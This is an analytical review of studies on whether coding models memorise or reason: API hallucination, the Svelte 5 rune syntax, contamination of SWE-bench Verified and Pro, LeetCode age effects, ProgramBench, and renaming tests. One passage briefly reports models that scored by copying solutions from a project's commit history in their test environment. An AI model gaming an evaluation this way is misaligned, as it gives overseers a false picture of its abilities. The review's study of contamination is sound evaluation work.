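When a model got a method's name right but the rest of the signature wrong, it had mixed up two real methods in about 86% of cases. For example, Java's `Hashtable` class has two methods called `remove`, and MagiCoder combined the return type of one with something like the parameters of the other. The models seem to have stored fragments and naming habits and put them together into something plausible. A model that looked up whole stored passages would rarely make this mistake.

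Wu and colleagues measured popularity by counting the GitHub repositories that import each package, and found a strong association between popularity and correct answers. This measure is rather coarse because a package contains many classes. Java's `HashMap`, which nearly every Java programmer uses, counts as no more popular than the least used class in its package. Popularity was also correlated with the length of a method's signature (0.44 to 0.51), and longer signatures give a model more to get wrong, so some of the apparent effect of one may be due to the other.

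The researchers then put a list of ten correct methods in the prompt, but at least 27.9% of the answers were still wrong. Missing facts can't explain errors about information in the prompt, although some of these failures may have had little to do with programming. Before the list was added, close to a third of the errors came from ignoring instructions, such as leaving out the return type. The models were weak by present standards and bad at following a format.

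### A company's own code

Private code is the extreme case, since models should have had no exposure to it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, ran a small pilot study on an internal project at Huawei. They had four open models fill in 100 calls to outside libraries and 100 calls to the project's own functions. On average, the models hallucinated 12.75% of the outside calls and 85.25% of the calls to the project's own functions.

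One such error involved a public Java project that simulates characters who may or may not react to what they observe. Its `Reaction` class stores whether a character reacts in a field called `react`. CodeLlama-7B had to write the call that reads this field and wrote `getReact()`, a sensible guess because Java programmers usually name such methods by putting "get" in front of the field's name. The project's author had called the method `willReact()`, which the model could not have worked out by reasoning about characters and their reactions.

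Chen and colleagues also tried giving the models more information. A list of valid functions reduced the hallucination rate for calls to the project's own code from 85% to 44%. This is a large improvement, but missing function names can't explain the many errors that remained. Including other files from the project helped more than retrieving a few similar code snippets, perhaps because a snippet alone doesn't show what kind of object the model is working with. The larger models were only slightly better than the smaller ones.

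Their own solution blocks every token that would lead to a function name not valid at that point in the program. It also adds a summary of the related files to the prompt. In tests on 416 samples from recent public Java projects, this reduced the share of calls with hallucinations by 74% compared with retrieving similar code. Blocking invalid names guarantees only that a function exists, but exact matches with the programmer's own call also more than doubled. The models often seem to have roughly identified the right function but got its name wrong, although the fuller prompt must account for some of the improvement.

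The 85% figure is easy to misuse because it comes from 100 calls in one project and from models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights, all released in 2023. The models had to complete a line of code without opening the file that defines the function. A present-day coding agent would open that file as one of its first steps. The figure therefore describes weak models working without the definition, and Willison's experience with agents in private codebases suggests that strong models seldom have to work that way.

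### Why React was easy and Svelte 5 was hard

By early 2025, models were scoring close to the maximum on general coding benchmarks. In May, *Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 99.4% on HumanEval. But web developers who used anything other than React were still complaining about the code that models wrote for them.

React had the advantage of enormous amounts of public code, and also of stability. The `useState` function dates from 2019 and works the same way today, so a blog post from that year still teaches a model something correct. Svelte, a smaller competitor, changed much of its syntax with version 5 in October 2024. Here is a click counter that also displays twice the count, first in the old style:

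```svelte
<script>
  let n = 0;
  $: double = n * 2;
</script>

<button on:click={() => n++}>{n}, doubled: {double}</button>
```

In Svelte 5 it becomes:

```svelte
<script>
  let n = $state(0);
  const double = $derived(n * 2);
</script>

<button onclick={() => n++}>{n}, doubled: {double}</button>
```

The words `$state` and `$derived` are "runes", keywords that mark which values can change and which depend on others. The logic is identical in both versions, but nearly all the Svelte code published by late 2024 used the old style. A model could therefore have trained on a lot of Svelte material and learned mostly the old style, and more exposure to Svelte in general would have strengthened that habit. The problem with Tavo, the invented library, is different because a model has nothing to remember.

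According to Svelte Themes' *Svelte Evals*, a typical result mixed the old and new styles. That is often worse than using the old style throughout, because Svelte 5 still accepts old components but rejects any that combine runes with `$:`. Suppose a component has five places where the versions differ, and a model picks the new form 80% of the time at each. If the choices were independent, only about a third of its components ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$) would use the new style throughout. A model that has written one rune is probably more likely to write the next, so the true figure would be higher.

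Version 4 of Tailwind, a popular library for styling web pages, caused similar trouble in January 2025. Its settings moved from a JavaScript file into the stylesheet, and several class names changed. The old `shadow-sm`, for a small shadow, became `shadow-xs`, and the old `shadow` became `shadow-sm`. A model that still writes `shadow-sm` for the small shadow produces a slightly different one, with no error message. Tailwind is common in public code, so a prediction based only on how often it appears there would have missed the problem.

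People who work on Svelte blame training data for models' errors with the framework. Ricciuti (2026), in *How I Taught LLMs How to Svelte*, calls it unfortunate that the Svelte 5 rewrite came out just before models became good at code, and says their performance "quickly degrades" outside the training set. Khromov (2025), in *This AI model writes Svelte 5 code PERFECTLY*, likewise attributes most models' difficulties to how little of the new syntax was in their training data. Both are well placed to know what the errors looked like, but neither ran an experiment that varied only exposure.

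### Nine small components

Khromov built SvelteBench to measure the problem. Each of its nine tasks is to write one small Svelte 5 component. According to Svelte Themes' *Svelte Bench*, the benchmark sends the instructions to a model and runs automated tests on the component the model generates, using a method like HumanEval's.

In May 2025, Khromov tested seven models with a condensed version of Svelte's documentation in the prompt. Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of 70 attempts per task.

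| Task | Feature of Svelte 5 | Passes out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| counter | a value that changes | 70 |
| derived | a value calculated from another | 70 |
| derived-by | the same, with a longer calculation | 70 |
| each | a list | 70 |
| hello-world | a minimal component | 69 |
| props | values passed in from outside | 69 |
| effect | code that runs when a value changes | 65 |
| snippets | reusable pieces of markup | 53 |
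| inspect | logging a value whenever it changes | 0 |

Excluding "inspect", the models passed 536 of 560 attempts, or 96%. They included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were not strong models even then. So Svelte 5 was not especially hard when the prompt supplied the facts. However, the condensed documentation in the prompt also includes a complete, working click counter, which a model could copy to pass the counter task.

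All seven models failed the "inspect" test all ten times, including those that had no trouble with the other tests. The condensed documentation explains `$state`, `$derived`, `$effect` and several other runes but leaves out `$inspect`, which may be why they failed. The test also has "known correctness issues", according to the benchmark, so a fault in the test could have caused some or all of the failures.

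The result for "snippets" suggests the opposite. The documentation covers snippets at length, with examples, and o3-mini and o4-mini passed every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed all ten attempts, and a lack of information doesn't explain those failures.

Scores then rose to the maximum. *Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 100% on SvelteBench* (2025), a developer's blog post, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed all nine tasks on every attempt, while the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the "inspect" task on 40% of attempts. By October 2026, about thirty models had a perfect score in the benchmark's public table.

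### Better reasoning or more Svelte?

This could reflect better reasoning, as models improved at programming between 2024 and 2026 and so could handle new syntax better. It could also reflect more exposure to that syntax. Two years after the release of Svelte 5, public code contained far more runes, and the tasks and their tests had been on GitHub, where they could have entered any model's training data.

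The May 2025 results make the second reading more plausible for most of the tasks. If mediocre models already passed 96% of the time with documentation, better reasoning had little left to improve. To pass without help, a model needed the facts, which a later training cut-off supplies. The same goes for "inspect", assuming that the test was sound, because a model can't work out from first principles what `$inspect` does, any more than it can work out `morrow`.

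Contamination could also have played a part. A model that passes a faulty test ten times out of ten might have learned what the test expects, but it is just as possible that someone had repaired the test by then. Separating these explanations would require new tasks that use the same runes, or the old tasks with the runes renamed, because more perfect scores on the nine public tasks would be consistent with both.

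Still, by late 2026 good models no longer fail at the basics of Svelte 5, even though it remains far less common than React. A test of nine tiny components doesn't show how the models compare on a whole application. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) tests agents on building web applications from scratch, and Claude Fable 5.2 led it in early December with 83.5%, taking about 40 minutes and $22 per application. But it reports only one overall score and doesn't compare frameworks.

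### Tests by the makers of a framework

Framework makers have good reason to run their own evaluations, since developers may drop a tool that their coding agent can't use. But they also have a stake in the results, especially when they test documentation they wrote, so their evaluations are useful mainly as examples of how to set up the tests.

The Svelte project offers a documentation server that agents can query while they work. In January 2026, the project tested GLM-4.7-FlashX, a very cheap model, with this server connected, on its own benchmark, SvelteBench 2.0 (Svelte, 2026). The model passed seven of nine tasks and 20 of 22 individual tests, at a total cost of three cents.

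The model had a lot of help in this test. The instructions for the counter specify "Svelte 5's `$state` rune", the very detail an inexperienced model would get wrong, and include the full test suite the component must pass. The model also worked in several steps. A good score therefore means that a cheap model can write Svelte 5 with this much help. Measuring how much the documentation server contributed would require a second run without it, with everything else unchanged. A set-up like *ai-sdk-bench*, a public tool that also tests agents on Svelte components with a documentation server, could be used for this comparison.

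The condensed documentation that Svelte publishes for models is written almost as a list of corrections, such as "instead of `let count = 0` you do `let count = $state(0)`". A manual for human beginners wouldn't need to start with what not to write. The maintainers evidently thought they had to correct a habit as well as supply missing information. Whether documentation that contradicts a model's habit can reliably override it is a separate question.

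### Choosing a library and being able to use it

If a user asks a model for a web page without naming a framework, there is a good chance that it will pick React. If the user asks for some arithmetic on a list of numbers in Python, the model may well import NumPy, a library for numerical work. Such habits are evidence of a preference, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that models can't do anything else.

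Models strongly prefer popular libraries and languages. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Zhang and colleagues, ACL 2026) found that models used popular libraries such as NumPy unnecessarily in up to 45% of cases. When asked for the starting code of projects that needed high performance, models chose Python 58% of the time, although it is slow and poorly suited to such projects.

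Exposure is the obvious explanation for these choices, and the recall view looks convincing here. An open request leaves the model free to continue in the most common way, which is Python with NumPy. Yet the same model may write good Rust, a much faster language, when asked, so its suggestions don't show everything it can do. About thirty models could write every component in the Svelte benchmark when asked for Svelte 5, but the benchmark didn't measure how many would have suggested Svelte to someone who just wanted a website. Ong and Vikati's study of Claude Code, which found near monopolies for a few products, measured only the suggestions.

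However, a model's preferences can also make it fail a task. In the Java study, Wu and colleagues asked each model to write an example program for one method at a time, using only methods it had already listed correctly. GPT-3.5 left the required method out of 5% of its examples, and MagiCoder out of 21%. Those examples failed the task, even if the model had in some sense learned the method. A company that wants its agents to use an internal library should check for omitted methods as well as made-up function names.

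Preferences also distort the benchmarks. WebDev Arena is a leaderboard where users describe a web page, two anonymous models build it, and the user picks the better one. In *WebDev Arena*, Willison pointed out that the leaderboard was really a benchmark of React, TypeScript and Tailwind. A model that is good with these popular tools could come first even if it was hopeless with all others. Such scores are likely to overstate how well a model would do at a company that uses other tools.

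There may be a feedback loop too. If models suggest React, people publish more React code, and the next generation of models trains on it. That would keep the preference for React going even if models were equally good with every framework.

### What else popular libraries have in their favour

Even if success rises with popularity, it doesn't follow that models succeed because they have seen more code, since popular libraries differ from rare ones in other ways.

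Popular libraries tend to have better documentation, more tutorials and more answered questions on forums. A model probably learns more from a thousand examples with explanations than from a thousand without, but counting function names in public code does not distinguish between them. Popular libraries also tend to have more regular designs, which may be part of why they became popular, and which make their function names easier to guess. A model's success with these libraries would then come partly from reasoning by analogy, and the correlation with exposure would be misleading.

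Later training is another difference. A model's skill with React may owe a good deal to practice like that provided by the Qwen Team's browser-tested samples, which a count of GitHub repositories doesn't measure. This part of the advantage doesn't particularly support the recall view, because a working program earns the same reward whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

Rare APIs are often new, and a model has had no exposure to an API released after its training cut-off. StarCoder2-15B made up a call for one of the rare functions in CloudAPIBench, a recent Amazon release. Averaging results for such functions with results for old but unpopular ones makes it harder to tell whether a model failed to retain an API that appeared a few times in its training data or was never trained on it at all.

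Finally, rare functions may just be harder to call, with longer names and more arguments. Jain and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing a varied set of functions at each level of frequency, and their documentation experiment gives a rough check on whether that worked. Without documentation, StarCoder2-3B scored 73 points lower on rare APIs than on frequent ones. With the right names and arguments in the prompt, it got at least 69% of the rare calls right, so the gap can't have been larger than 31 points. A short list of arguments wouldn't have closed so much of the gap if the rare functions were that much harder in themselves, so at least 42 of the 73 points came from facts the model lacked.

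## Whether benchmark scores come from having seen the answers

Models learn to program from public code, and many of the problems people use to test them come from the same code. This can lead to contamination, where a model has seen the answers during training. It happened to SWE-bench Verified, whose scores developers routinely quoted when they released new models in 2024 and 2025.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

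Open-source projects keep a public list of issues, which are bug reports and requests for changes. When somebody fixes an issue, the fix goes into the project, usually with tests, and all of this stays on GitHub. SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns these records into coding problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a model gets the text of an issue from one of 12 Python projects, along with the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to fix the issue. The model isn't shown the human programmer's fix or the tests, which check that the issue is fixed and nothing else has broken.

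Many of the original problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which make up SWE-bench Verified. The best score on this set rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and Digital Applied (2026) reports a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June.

The model can't look up the human fix during the test, but the fix is publicly available online. One of the 12 projects is Django, a popular framework for building websites in Python, and its code, release notes and discussions are the kind of text that developers train models on.

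### Questions with too little information

One way to detect recall is to withhold information a model would need to work out the answer. *Codex Hacks HackerRank* did this in 2022. In 88 of its exercises, the first sentence didn't reveal what the program should do. Given only that sentence, Codex still wrote a valid solution to 33 of them.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, applied the same idea to SWE-bench Verified, using three tasks. In the first, a model gets the project's name and the issue text, and has to name the file that needs changing without seeing any code or even a list of files. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of the problems. On 245 similar problems from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas, all ten models in the study scored below 53%.

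Some issues contain the answer or a strong hint. One quotes the line `from sklearn import linear_model`, which narrows the search considerably. Liang and colleagues therefore also report accuracy separately for issues that mention no file path or import.

In the second task, they deleted every function that the human fix had changed and asked the model to write the missing functions, given the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token runs in the model's code also appeared in the human version. The table gives the filtered results for the first task and the text overlap for the second.

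| Source of the issues | Right file, o3 (%) | Right file, average of ten models (%) | Text overlap, Claude Opus 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70 | 59 | 34.9 |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 63 | 57 | 28.7 |
| Mostly newer issues, same projects | 50 | 39 | 18.2 |
| Seven other popular projects | 47 | 37 | 13.9 |

Naming the right file does not show that a model has memorised the fix, because it may have memorised only how the project is laid out. A programmer who has used scikit-learn for years could often guess where a bug is from the same knowledge.

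Nearly all of the drop in file-naming accuracy occurs between SWE-bench's own issues and newer ones from the same projects, and switching to other projects makes little further difference. Liang and colleagues also argue that models are biased towards the 12 projects themselves, but the filtered figures give this little support. The drop doesn't have to mean that models had seen the answers, since some newer issues may concern files that didn't exist when the model trained.

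The overlap in the second task is harder to attribute to programming conventions, because they should produce about as much overlap on new issues as on old ones, and Claude Opus 4 had almost twice as much on the old ones. But o3-mini named the right file for 60% of the filtered problems in SWE-bench Verified with a text overlap of only 3.6%, so a model can apparently learn how a project is organised without being able to reproduce its text.

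In the third task, the model gets the lines just before the code that the human fix changed and has to continue from there. Claude Opus 4 reproduced the human version word for word on 31.6% of the problems, and o3-mini, the lowest, on 11.7%. Some of these matches may be one-line changes that are easy to guess from the lines before them. Liang and colleagues ran this task only on SWE-bench Verified, so there is no comparison on newer code and it's unclear how many matches were easy guesses.

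### Reciting the fix

OpenAI tested for recall more aggressively. It had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem in the benchmark over 15 turns. GPT-5 was given the answers and could adapt its approach to the replies. All three models reproduced the human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some problems.

Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix to Django's username check, down to the punctuation, when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact line that the human programmer had added when given a number and part of an issue's title, which was about logging in without a username. That line also checks for a missing password, which the title doesn't mention.

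An interrogator that knows the answers may give them away, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI doesn't say how many problems each model could recite, so its examples show that recall happens, but not how common it is.

OpenAI also examined the 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the issue never mentioned.

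Exposure helps most with problems like these. One issue is a request to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show variable types. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue. A model may write a correct fix but fail the tests because it gave the function a different name. A model that has memorised the human fix can reproduce the name, which is otherwise as hard to derive as Tavo's `morrow`.

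Exposure to the project can help even if the model doesn't remember the fix. In one Django problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Knowing this gave the model an advantage that the benchmark wasn't meant to measure, though a well-informed human programmer could have known it too.

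The faulty problems also give a rough idea of how much exposure raises scores. There are about 82 of them (59.4% of 138), or 16% of the benchmark. A score of 95.0% leaves only 25 failures, so Claude Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82. Some of these may have been solvable without exposure, since OpenAI calls them "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model could guess the name `get_annotation` for a function that gets an annotation. But lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all 57, and for many of them the model more likely used information that wasn't in the issue or the code.

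### The recommended replacement

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. When OpenAI had questioned models about both benchmarks, it found fewer and milder cases of recall on SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix from it.

The new benchmark also had faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, done with Claude's help. The most common fault was that tests barely checked the requested feature. In one problem, the tests wrongly expected an operator meaning "is not one of" to return false for a value that was not in the list. A commenter who had audited the whole set found that 15 to 24% of the problems were unsolvable, some because the tests required exact class names. The commenter wrote that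 a model could pass those tests only by reading the maintainers' minds or from memory.

OpenAI reached a similar view later in the year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Investigating agents supervised by a human counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. By then the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It's hard to tell how much of that rise was due to skill, because tests that are too strict fail correct work and tests that are too lenient pass incomplete work. A score can also rise because a model finds the answer in its test environment rather than recalling it or working it out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions models that copied solutions from a project's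 commit history.

### Older problems and newer ones

GPT-4's failures on new Codeforces problems suggested comparing problems by age as another test for recall. Jo and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and 1,191 exercises from LeetCode, a site where many programmers practise for job interviews. LeetCode numbers its exercises in the order it adds them, and people label each one easy, medium or hard. GPT-4o solved 77% of the 309 easy exercises, 64% of the 572 medium ones and 48% of the 310 hard ones. Within the medium and hard groups, it failed more often on higher-numbered, and therefore newer, exercises. Jo and colleagues graph this decline but don't quantify it. They drew similar conclusions from a trial of five models on 90 exercises, in which GPT-4o scored 79%, Llama 3 64%, GPT-3.5 59%, StarCoder2 46% and Gemini 1.5 41%.

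Jo and colleagues infer that GPT-4o was relying on memory, since older exercises are more likely to be in its training data. This is plausible, but they didn't count how many solutions to each exercise are online. The difficulty labels may also have drifted over the years, so that a recent "medium" exercise is harder than an early one. They could have checked for drift using LeetCode's record of its users' success rate on each exercise, although people memorise old exercises too.

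The easy exercises don't fit the view that scores come from recall very well. The abstract of Jo and colleagues' paper reports the decline regardless of difficulty, but the results section reports it only for medium and hard exercises. If GPT-4o did about as well on new easy exercises as on old ones, it can't have depended much on having seen the old ones.

A problem's recency is a much better proxy for exposure right at the training cut-off, because exposure stops there and there is no reason for problems to become harder on the same date. A sudden drop in scores at the cut-off, like GPT-4's on Codeforces, is good evidence of recall. A gradual decline over a website's whole history could come from less exposure, harder problems or both.

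Jo and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword the exercises by replacing one, two or three keywords in each with synonyms, so that "hats" became "headwear" and "people" became "individuals". Of 750 exercises that GPT-4o had solved in the original wording, it solved 93% with one word changed, 90.9% with two and 90.7% with three. It made little difference whether the synonym was rarer or more common than the original word.

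The paper treats these failures as further evidence that models have little ability to reason, but it reports no second run of the original wording. A language model's answers usually vary between attempts, and if GPT-4o had a 93% chance of repeating each success, it would have scored 93% without any rewording. With two more words changed, it solved only 14 fewer of the 750 exercises, a smaller drop than one would expect from a model that depended on the exact text. But the prompts included LeetCode's own function names, so a model that had memorised an exercise could still have recognised it. Replacing a few words with synonyms is too small a change to show whether GPT-4o had memorised the exercises.

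The study also leaves out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Jo and colleagues doubt that this would matter much for LeetCode exercises, but they didn't test it, and their strongest model dates from 2024.

### Questions about real projects

Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) do use the training cut-off in *Beyond Code Snippets*. They took 482 questions about open-source Java projects from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and put them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o without giving the models access to the projects' code. Two language models then marked each reply from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the answer that the original questioner had accepted.

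Claude's average score fell from 6.59 on questions from before its cut-off to 5.44 on later ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Neither drop is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.0009 and p = 0.0024). The GPT-4o figures may understate the difference, because Alebachew and colleagues put the model's cut-off at 1 June 2024, but the version they used came out in May. Some of the "before" questions may therefore have been new to it.

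Alebachew and colleagues attribute the drop to memorisation. They point out that some replies copied the accepted answer almost verbatim, including distinctive technical phrases. However, one of their examples is the advice to replace Java's `int` with `Integer`, a standard remedy when a value may be missing. Two people could easily give that advice independently.

There are two other explanations for the drop. Later questions may concern newer versions of a project, in which case the model failed because it lacked facts about those versions, rather than because it had no memorised answer. The kind of question people posted may also have changed. The paper notes that by 2024 many programmers were asking a chatbot first. Someone who got a good answer there had no reason to post on Stack Overflow, so the questions that still reached the site would tend to be ones that models couldn't answer.

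When Alebachew and colleagues let the models search the project's code, the average mark rose from 6.59 to 7.00 on the earlier questions and from 5.44 to 5.68 on the later ones, so the gap didn't narrow. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the models did worse on the later questions because they lacked information. But the code doesn't always contain the information needed to answer a question. Many questions were about configuration or how several products work together, and the models did worst on those.

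Scores correlated only weakly with a project's popularity (below 0.22 for measures such as GitHub stars). In the cloud API study, by contrast, frequency had a large effect. The difference may be because even the least popular project in this collection had 958 stars.

### Rebuilding programs that models have probably seen

If having seen the code were enough, a model trained on the source code of SQLite, a widely used database, should be able to write SQLite again. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this. In each of its 200 tasks, an agent gets a finished program that it can run but not read, together with the manual. The agent has six hours, without internet access, to write source code in any language for a program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests, typically several hundred per program, compare the two programs.

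The originals are all open-source projects on GitHub, half of them with more than 2,000 stars, so models have probably trained on most of them. Yet none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested in May 2026 rebuilt any program completely. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Snorkel AI reports that, a week later, GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve a task. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in December 2026.

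These results show that a model can train on a program's source code and still be unable to reproduce the program on request. A typical fix in SWE-bench is a few lines long, while the median program here has 8,635 lines. A model can recall the whole answer to a small problem much more easily than to a large one.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a revised set of 50 such tasks, suggests a further reason. Language models often learn a fact in only one direction, so a model trained on "A is B" may not be able to say what B is. Similarly, a model may be able to describe what a piece of source code does but not reconstruct the code from its behaviour. Vetto offers this only as an analogy.

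The models' partial successes weren't wholesale copies either. Among attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median program had 1,173 lines and three files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files in the original. A model could still have remembered particular algorithms.

Yang and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent had to avoid the original's programming language, which should lower a model's score if it was reproducing the source from memory. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, but three GPT models each improved by 4.2% and the others scored about the same. The two Claude models may have been relying on memorised code, or the new language may have suited them less.

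The low scores aren't good evidence of weak reasoning. An agent fails a task if it misses one test out of hundreds, and some models used very few of the steps they were allowed. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 steps per program, out of a permitted 1,000, and wrote nearly all of its code in one go.

### Whether the model could have solved the problem anyway

How far contamination inflates a score depends on how many of the remembered answers the model could have worked out without remembering them. Liang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 scored just over 70% on SWE-bench with tools, and that it reproduced human code word for word on 31.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. These figures suggest a rough range for its score without memorised answers, from at least 38% if it could have solved none of those problems to just over 70% if it could have solved them all. The lower figure isn't a firm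 minimum, because a model may remember a fix without being able to recite it.

Problems with no published answer are a more direct test. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the benchmark DeepSWE consists of new tasks written for real projects, not tasks taken from existing code. One task is to add `value[start:end:step]` to the programming language ABS so that programmers can pick out items at regular intervals. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of these tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%.

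On SWE-bench Verified the order was reversed, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% and GPT-5.5 at 82.6%, according to Digital Applied. The lower scores on DeepSWE don't measure how much recall had helped, because its solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro. The tasks also included some familiar material. For example, Python has long had the same notation for selecting items, so a model could borrow the idea. But it still had to work out how to add the feature to ABS, because there was no existing fix to remember.

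## Whether success survives changed wording, changed names and missing library calls

A problem that leaked into a model's training data can still be a useful test if someone first rewords it or renames its variables. These changes shouldn't hurt a model that works out its answer, because the problem is the same, but a model that reproduces a stored answer may no longer recognise the text. Jo and colleagues' synonym test was a mild version of this, and GPT-4o still solved about nine in ten exercises.

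The change must leave the problem the same. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares two ways of replacing the names in a program. The first gives every occurrence of a name the same replacement, so the program behaves as before. The second picks a random replacement for each occurrence, so the program may store a value under one name and look for it under another. A model may fail on this second version even if it reasons correctly, because the renaming may have broken the program.

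### A score for sudden falls

Djiré and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. For a single problem, their memorisation advantage is

$$\text{ma}(M,x,y)=\left|\,p_\theta(y\mid x)-p_\theta(y\mid x')\,\right|$$

Here $x$ is a problem from the training data, $y$ is its answer, and $x'$ is a similar problem that the model has not seen. The two terms are the probabilities that model $M$ gives to the answer in each case.

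Outsiders seldom know which problems were in the training data, so the study estimates the advantage from a model's response to larger and larger changes:

1. Make five altered versions of a problem, each further from the original than the last. If the problem is in English, a small language model called BART paraphrases it. If it consists of code, a script gives random new names to more and more of the variables.
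2. Ask the model for three answers to each version, including the original.
3. Average the model's performance on each version, which gives $m_0$ to $m_5$.
4. Take the largest fall from one version to the next:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\max_{j}\,\left(m_j-m_{j+1}\right)$$

Here are two invented models:

| | Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
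| Model B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Both models lose 0.65 in total, but A has a sensitivity of 0.55 and B only 0.13. The formula is based on the assumption that performance drops suddenly when a model has memorised an answer and gradually when it has learned a skill. To illustrate this, Djiré and colleagues had GPT-4o complete a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC text. With small changes to the wording, its performance collapsed on the poem but declined gradually on the BBC text.

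They then measured the sensitivity of their eight models, which had 7 to 33 billion weights, on the 19 benchmarks. StarCoder's sensitivity was about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, whereas QwenCoder's stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. StarCoder's training data included APPS, so the method detected a known case of exposure. But the data also included CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, and StarCoder's sensitivity wasn't unusually high on that benchmark.

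Sensitivity was surprisingly low on two benchmarks that researchers have often suspected of contamination. On Defects4J, a set of real bugs from Java projects, it was 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other bug-fixing benchmarks. On CVEFixes, which pairs code containing known security flaws with the corrected code, it was below 0.1 for every model. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns from this material.

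### Why the score is hard to interpret

Djiré and colleagues concede that high sensitivity may reflect a gap in knowledge rather than memorisation. A model that barely knows a technique may handle the usual description of it but fail on an unusual one. Some of their results seem to fit this explanation better. All the models were more sensitive when writing tests (0.4 to 0.7) than when summarising code (below 0.3). Writing tests is harder, and it would be odd if the models had memorised far more tests than summaries.

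Low sensitivity is ambiguous too. A model that has seen an item many times may learn to tolerate small changes to it, and Djiré and colleagues think this may have happened with Defects4J and CVEFixes. If so, the most thoroughly memorised benchmarks could appear the least contaminated. A model that fails on every version of a problem also has a sensitivity of zero.

Chance also raises the score. Suppose each of a model's answers has a 50% chance of passing, whatever the wording, and performance on each version is the share of three independent answers that pass. Performance then has a 96% chance of falling by at least a third somewhere in the series. Djiré and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers vary less, and they averaged three repetitions, but averaging doesn't remove the bias from picking the largest fall each time. A benchmark that a model passes about half the time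 may therefore look more memorised than one it nearly always passes.

The study would have been more convincing if it had made the same changes to problems the models could not have seen. If performance fell just as suddenly on those, memorisation couldn't be the reason.

### Four ways to hide a name

Programmers choose names to tell other people what a program does, but the computer would run it just as well with any other names. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced the names in four ways:

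- **Placeholders** such as `class1` and `var2`, which still show whether something is a class or a variable.
- **Lookalikes**, which are long strings of nearly identical characters.
- **Terms from another field**, such as `adrenaline_fd` in a program that has nothing to do with medicine.
- **Misleading names**, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up.

They then gave four models a program and an input, and asked for the exact output. The programs were 37 complicated classes from a benchmark called ClassEval and 96 solutions to programming contest problems. They prompted the models to go through the code step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on the contest programs.

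| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Lookalikes | Another field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Every kind of renaming lowered every model's score, although names don't affect a program's output. Le, Pham and colleagues infer that familiar names help a model retrieve memorised results. But lookalike names lowered scores the most, by 14 points on average, and a careful human would also lose track of a dozen variables that differ by one character. Misleading names lowered scores by only three points on average, though they are as unfamiliar in that program as the placeholders. If the models had mainly been using names to look up answers, misleading names should have lowered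 scores at least as much as placeholders did.

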